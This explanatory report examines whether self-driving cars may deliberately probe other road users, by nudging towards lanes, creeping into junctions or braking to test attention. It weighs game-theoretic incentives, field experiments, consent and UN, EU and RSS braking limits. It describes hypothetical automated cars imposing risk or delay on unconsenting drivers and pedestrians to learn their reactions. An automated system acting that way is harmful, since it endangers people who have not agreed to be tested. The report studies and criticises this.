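The typical driver who cut in front of a Waymo was going about 7 km/h faster than it, compared with about 4 km/h faster for a human-driven vehicle. Alhuraish and colleagues take this as support for exploitation, but the higher relative speed also means that the gap in front of the Waymo was growing faster, which makes a short gap less dangerous. The researchers also point out that Waymos leave more space ahead, which alone may affect where people cut in. They recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 metres, which could invite more cut-ins.

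The dataset dates from 2021, before Waymo's cars adopted the more assertive style that a company manager described in 2025, so drivers may treat the current cars differently. Alhuraish and colleagues also cite a 2022 field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated car, which the researchers attributed to people exploiting the car.

A driver can exploit a car's reputation only if they recognise the car. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes research in which people changed their behaviour around automated cars only when they could identify them by sight. An unmarked car might therefore get more natural reactions, but other drivers would be less likely to know that a machine was testing them. The Delft experiment suggests that people would still react to how an unmarked car drives.

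### Getting a response without risking a crash

The threat of a crash may be unnecessary if ignoring the car is inconvenient or uncomfortable. Camara and Fox explain that a designer can replace a rare, severe penalty with a milder, more frequent one. They mention sounding the horn and spraying water, but their work focuses on the car coming close enough to make someone uncomfortable.

In the payoff example, suppose that when neither side gives way, the car continues briefly and then backs out safely, so the driver loses some time or comfort instead of crashing. If that loss is equivalent to D seconds, the driver does better by giving way when q exceeds 2/(D − 2).

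| Driver's loss if neither gives way | How often the car must go on |
|---|---|
| 10,000 s (a crash) | 1 in 5,000 encounters |
| 12 s | 1 in 5 |
| 6 s | 1 in 2 |
| 4 s or less | Even every time is not enough |

A mild penalty can therefore work, but only if the car imposes it often and the driver finds it worse than giving way. A slight drift that a driver can ignore without consequence is unlikely to be enough. The example leaves out that some drivers will make room out of courtesy, even without a penalty.

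*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving vehicle that carried a safety operator. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps so that they moved slowly too. The vehicle used the model to choose its speed, counting a collision as equal to a loss of 100 seconds.

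People became more likely to slow down as they approached the collision point, roughly as the model predicts. The model fitted their behaviour best when a collision, or just being very close to the vehicle, was weighted the same as losing three seconds. So people may yield even when the penalty for not yielding is far less severe than a real crash.

The experiment can't separate discomfort from other reasons for yielding. Participants knew that the operator would stop the vehicle if they were in danger, and that the crossing would then count as failed. An earlier laboratory study, in which pairs of people walked towards each other, also gave a value of about three seconds. In virtual reality, where the car could appear to hit them, participants behaved as if almost no time saved was worth a collision. The value may therefore be low mostly because people were confident that no one would get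 hurt.

The operator had to make three emergency stops. Each time, the pedestrian admitted to deliberately testing the operator and said they would have been less aggressive if no one had been there to stop the vehicle. This is direct evidence that some people will push further when they know that something will stop the vehicle. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested situations, but that figure is a poor guide to how often they would win on a real road, because the experimenter kept the contest fairly even by moving the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and farther away after a pedestrian lost.

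Drivers can also yield because the car has right of way, without any penalty from the car. In the virtual intersection, drivers crossed ahead of the human-like car in 69% of encounters when they had priority and 45% when the car did. The car had learned from human behaviour and may have driven differently in the two cases, so the drivers' choices may not explain the whole difference. With the car that always gave way, the gap was much smaller, with drivers crossing first in 81% and 72% of encounters. A car that never uses its right of way probably loses much of the benefit of having it.

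Even under a hard constraint, the car can go first when it has enough room, as the shielded car tested by Inala and colleagues did, or begin a merge that it can safely abandon.

These replies answer the claim that a car with firm collision avoidance must freeze, but they don't remove the incentive for drivers to exploit the car. In heavy traffic, the car may have no safe gap to take unless another driver makes room. A driver who knows it will retreat can then keep it waiting, and what they learn from one car may apply to every car running the same software. Designers can make this less rewarding, for example by having the car take the next safe gap promptly, but they can't make the threat of a crash credible without giving up firm collision avoidance.

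### Have other drivers agreed to be tested?

The volunteers in these experiments consented to take part, though the Delft group did not tell its volunteers about the automated cars. Other people on the road have not consented to being tested, and a driver can't easily opt out of an encounter with a car in the next lane.

One view is that a car doesn't need a driver's permission to test them, because nudging is part of ordinary driving. Sadigh and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a human driver who edges towards another lane to see whether someone will make room. People don't ask permission before inching out at a junction, and others understand the movement as a request. The person being tested may also benefit, because if the test shows that they are distracted, the car can stay out of their way.

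One objection is that the manoeuvre may look the same but have a different purpose. Camara and Fox write that engineers have almost no precedent for systems that deliberately harm the public, even when more people benefit overall. Their closest comparison is a Facebook experiment, widely criticised in 2014, that showed some users negative news without their consent to see how it affected them. The harm from one probe may be small, but a company can repeat it on a scale no human driver could. If its cars delayed a million drivers a day by two seconds each, those drivers would lose a total of about 560 hours a day.

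The comparison with Facebook is strongest when a car tests drivers mainly to collect data. It is weaker when the car needs to know how a driver will react so that it can complete a manoeuvre it has an ordinary reason to make. In a lane change, the other driver can see that the car is trying to move over and can refuse by not making room. A car that brakes on an open road to find out whether the driver behind is awake gives that driver no such choice, and endangers them if they aren't.

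It also matters whether the other person can still avoid a collision themselves. Camara and Fox define a trust zone, in which one side can no longer avoid a collision but the other can. Suppose a car two metres wide approaches at 5 metres per second, and a pedestrian in its path walks at 1.4 metres per second. The pedestrian needs 1.4 seconds to clear the car's width, during which the car travels about 7 metres. If the car can stop within 3.5 metres, the pedestrian depends entirely on it to brake when it is between 3.5 and 7 metres away.

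A probe needs a much stronger justification if it doesn't leave the pedestrian free to step aside or slow down. Even if the car is certain to stop, the pedestrian can't know that, and may be frightened or move suddenly to escape.

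## What do safety rules let a car impose on other drivers?

A designer who wants to limit what a probe imposes on other drivers can take some numerical limits from vehicle regulations. The UN rules on automated lane changes limit how hard a lane change may make another driver brake. They don't mention probing, but a nudge towards an occupied lane is often the start of a lane change.

### The limit on making someone brake

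The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers steering systems, including those that change lanes after the driver switches on the indicator. The system has to cancel the manoeuvre before crossing the line if a driver approaching in the target lane would need to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay far enough back. The smallest acceptable gap is

0.4·d + d²/(2 × 3) + v × 1,

where v is the speed of the lane-changing car and d is how much faster the approaching driver is travelling. The first term is the distance the driver closes in the 0.4 seconds before braking. The second is the distance they close while braking at 3 m/s² until the speeds match. The third leaves the two cars as far apart as the lane-changing car travels in one second.

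The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to cars that drive themselves on motorway-type roads while a human stays ready to take over. Such a car must aim not to make an approaching driver slow down, particularly when the lane change isn't urgent. If traffic makes it necessary, that driver's braking is again limited to 3 m/s² with a one-second gap, unless national traffic rules are more specific. The 0.4-second delay applies only if the car has had the approaching vehicle in full view for at least a second while moving towards the line. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds. If the driver behind is going at the same speed or slower, the gap when the car crosses the line must be at least the distance that driver covers in one second.

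The table applies these rules to a car travelling at 20 m/s. The last column shows how late a driver with the smaller gap could start braking at 3 m/s² and still avoid a crash.

| Speed of the driver behind | Gap needed, 0.4 s delay | Gap needed, 1.4 s delay | Latest reaction that avoids a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 20.0 m | 20.0 m | Any |
| 22 m/s | 21.5 m | 23.5 m | 10.4 s |
| 25 m/s | 26.2 m | 31.2 m | 4.4 s |
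| 30 m/s | 40.7 m | 50.7 m | 2.4 s |

Hardly anyone who didn't see a car coming starts braking within 0.4 seconds of it crossing a line, but the one-second gap makes up for much of this optimistic assumption. At 25 m/s, even the three-second driver from the braking test slows to the other car's speed with 7 metres to spare. At 30 m/s, that driver hits the car at about 6 m/s. The gap based on a 1.4-second delay would prevent this crash and leave 4 metres between the cars.

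The permitted braking also depends on why the car is changing lanes. If the human hasn't taken over when asked, or the system has failed, the car may have to change lanes to reach a safe place to stop. Regulation 157 then raises the limit to 3.7 m/s².

### A nudge into an occupied lane

Suppose the car and a driver in the next lane are both travelling at 20 m/s, with the driver 10 metres behind. Regulation 157 requires a 20-metre gap before the car's front wheel crosses the line, so the car can't cross to test whether the driver will make room, however much it would learn.

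The autonomous car can switch on its indicator if it expects enough space to open shortly. If the driver slows at 1 m/s², the gap reaches the permitted size after about 3.6 seconds, when the driver is doing 16.4 m/s and is 16.4 metres behind. The indicator tests how the driver will react, and the driver can refuse to make room without being put in danger.

Drifting towards the line and pausing to see how another driver reacts is harder to reconcile with the rules. Regulation 157 requires a reason for a regular lane change, such as overtaking or a blocked lane, and learning about a driver isn't among its examples. The car must also aim to approach and cross the line in one continuous movement, without undue delay, and in a way that others can predict. Regulation 79 is stricter because it requires the system to cancel the lane change if the sideways movement isn't continuous.

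But a car under Regulation 157 may abandon a lane change and steer back if the situation requires it. So a car that intends to change lanes can begin to do so, see that the other driver isn't yielding, and return. The regulation gives less support for drifting without intending to change lanes, because the car must otherwise aim to move stably within its lane to avoid confusing other road users.

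Regulation 157 sets no equivalent limit on how hard a car may make the driver behind brake by slowing in its own lane, as the braking test does. It restricts the car's own braking during a lane change to 2 m/s², except in an emergency or when the car must reach a stopping place. It also classes braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, a response to an imminent collision. The test's 3 m/s² falls below that threshold, so an approval authority would have to judge it against general duties, such as driving smoothly and avoiding unreasonable risk.

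An amendment has since limited regular lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles, according to *UN R157* (2025). The source is a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

Germany objected to the formula in Regulation 79 because it requires gaps that don't usually occur in some traffic. Germany's proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as superseded, would have let manufacturers write their own formula if they kept the same safety principle. The objection is reasonable for a busy motorway, where the legally required one-second gap could cause the frozen robot problem. It is weaker for slow traffic, because at 5 m/s a driver travelling at the same speed has to be only 5 metres behind.

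### Limits for driverless cars in Europe

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies the lane-change values from Regulation 157 to fully automated vehicles. It adds a rule for turning and crossing, which matters for a car that inches into an intersection to see whether other drivers will stop.

When the car turns into a road, drivers with priority in the target lane should not have to slow down. The rule also sets a minimum time to collision, based on a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². If the car pulls out at 5 m/s in front of a driver travelling at 15 m/s, the gap shrinks by 15 metres while the driver reacts and by another 16.7 metres while they brake to 5 m/s. The driver must therefore be at least 31.7 metres away when the car pulls out, or 3.2 seconds from impact if neither changes speed.

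If the car crosses the driver's path instead, the driver may have to stop completely. At 15 m/s, stopping takes 60 metres, a distance the driver would cover in four seconds without braking. A creeping car that entered the path when the driver was any closer than that would rely on the driver reacting faster or braking harder than the rule allows for.

Manufacturers may use other values if they document their assumptions, support them with data from cars in service, and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left the values of 1.5 seconds and 3 m/s² unchanged.

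The 2022 regulation also has a footnote that could help set the crash penalty. It gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative target for bringing automated vehicles to market. A car that probed ten times an hour would meet this target only if each probe had at most a one-in-100-million chance of causing a death, even if the rest of its driving were perfectly safe. The United States has about one road death for every 150 police-recorded crashes. At that ratio, the target would allow one crash in about 670,000 probes. For the 2016 planner, a probe that removes all doubt between two driver types would stay within this limit only if the crash penalty were at least 460,000 nats.

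That calculation gives equal weight to people inside and outside the car, as the regulation requires. A manufacturer could not justify a probe by arguing that it shifts danger from the passengers to the driver being tested.

### The new global rules

In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One of the two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in early December. According to a notification from the United Nations (2026), it will take effect at the end of a six-month period that began on 30 July, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

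The other is a global technical regulation, which doesn't bind robotaxis in the United States by itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of the regulation.

The draft is unlikely to settle how hard a probe may make another driver brake. The law firm Sidley analysed the draft in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) and found general duties, such as not causing a collision, but no quantitative performance requirements.

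The draft UN regulation also has a clause against unreasonably disrupting traffic. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises guidance that the United Kingdom proposed in April 2026 to clarify that the clause permits normal interaction, even when other road users have to adjust their speed. Its examples are joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at an unprotected turn. Under that reading, a merging car may make others adjust their speed, but whether a car may do so only to learn how they react would depend on what counts as normal interaction.

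### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another source of numbers is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It defines a safe following distance as

v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

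or zero if the result is negative.

v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming it accelerates at rate a the whole time. The third term is its stopping distance from the resulting higher speed if it brakes at b_min, the least braking that counts as a proper response. The last term is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the model allows for.

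Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is one second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The safe distance is

20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The distance rises to 128.5 metres with a response time of three seconds. The formula is exact, but the protection it gives depends on the values the designer chooses.

RSS makes the rear driver responsible for keeping this distance. In the braking test, the driver 20 metres behind is already too close under these values. If the front car brakes at 3 m/s² and the rear driver hits it, the rear driver has failed to follow safely. So even though the people in the front car may get hurt, RSS doesn't rule out the test, whereas a worst-case shield would.

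A nudge is different because the car doing it creates the danger. When two cars are too close lengthwise to share a lane, RSS requires them to keep a safe sideways distance. That distance covers how far each could move towards the other while responding and then stopping its sideways movement, plus a small allowance for normal weaving. The nudging car may drift towards the other only until it reaches this distance.

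Under RSS, right of way is also given, not taken, so a car can't use its priority to justify hitting someone who fails to yield. This is compatible with testing whether another driver will make room, as long as the car waits for the driver to respond and doesn't proceed merely because it expects them to yield. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. If a front car is testing the driver behind by braking and that driver isn't responding, it should therefore end the test and accelerate if the road ahead is clear, regardless of who would be to blame for a collision.

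### Reasonable assumptions and distracted drivers

*IEEE 2846-2022*, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the assumptions that safety models for automated driving make about other road users. For a set of common traffic situations, it lists the characteristics a model has to put reasonable bounds on, including how hard another driver might accelerate or brake, how quickly they might move sideways and how long they might take to respond. It doesn't prescribe values for these bounds, so two cars could both follow the standard while making very different assumptions about other drivers.

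A reasonable bound is narrower than the worst case that a strict shield assumes. The table shows the difference for the 6 m/s braking test, in which the driver starts 15 metres behind. The first row uses the values from the EU turning rule, although that rule doesn't apply to this manoeuvre.

| Assumed driver behind | Gap lost | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts in 1.5 s, brakes at 3 m/s² | 9.0 m | 6.0 m |
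| Reacts in 3 s, brakes at 4 m/s² | 16.5 m | Collision |
| Never brakes | No limit | Collision |

A planner that used the first row as its hard constraint would approve the test, with an apparent margin of 6 metres. The three-second driver would still hit the car, even though the test satisfied the constraint.

One defence is that no car could drive in traffic if it had to protect everyone from every possible mistake. If a child runs into the road, the car has to brake even though the driver behind may be looking at a phone. This defence is much weaker when the car brakes only to see how another driver reacts. Regulation 157 forbids a car to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Distraction is foreseeable, since more than half of the drivers in Gao's rear-end recordings had been doing something else before the car ahead braked. A collision during a test is also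 easy to prevent, because the car can skip the test.

A designer could therefore use one set of assumptions for manoeuvres the car needs to make and a stricter set for probes. For the braking test, the stricter set might allow for a driver who never brakes, provided the car keeps enough clear road ahead to speed up again.

### What companies and investigators have done

Companies have been more open about making their cars assertive than about how those cars learn from other drivers. In 2025, a Waymo manager used the phrase "confidently assertive" to describe how its cars make progress in traffic. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a driver-assistance profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its other profiles. In response, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information.

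Neither example is evidence of probing, since a car can drive assertively without learning anything from the other driver's reaction. An investigator would need the planner's records to distinguish probing from assertive driving.

Responsibility also differs between the two companies' systems, because a Waymo robotaxi has no human driver, whereas Tesla's system requires one to supervise it. The UN rules for driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, likewise leave the driver responsible for controlling the car. If such a system moved slightly towards another car to test how the other driver would react, the supervising human would be responsible for a manoeuvre they had not chosen and might not recognise as a test.

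Official investigations have mostly concerned traffic violations. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an evaluation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driver-assistance system had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. The same month, it began investigating Waymo after one of its robotaxis drove around a stopped school bus, and Waymo recalled its software in December. Neither case involves a car testing how other drivers react.

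The closest precedent for the braking test is an investigation of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. NHTSA opened it in 2024 after motorcyclists ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles that had braked unexpectedly. It examined the braking as a possible safety defect even though the motorcyclists had hit the vehicles from behind. In 2025, Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles to reduce the risk of unexpected hard braking. Nothing suggests that the vehicles were testing the motorcyclists. A company whose cars braked deliberately to test whether other drivers were paying attention could expect at least as much scrutiny.
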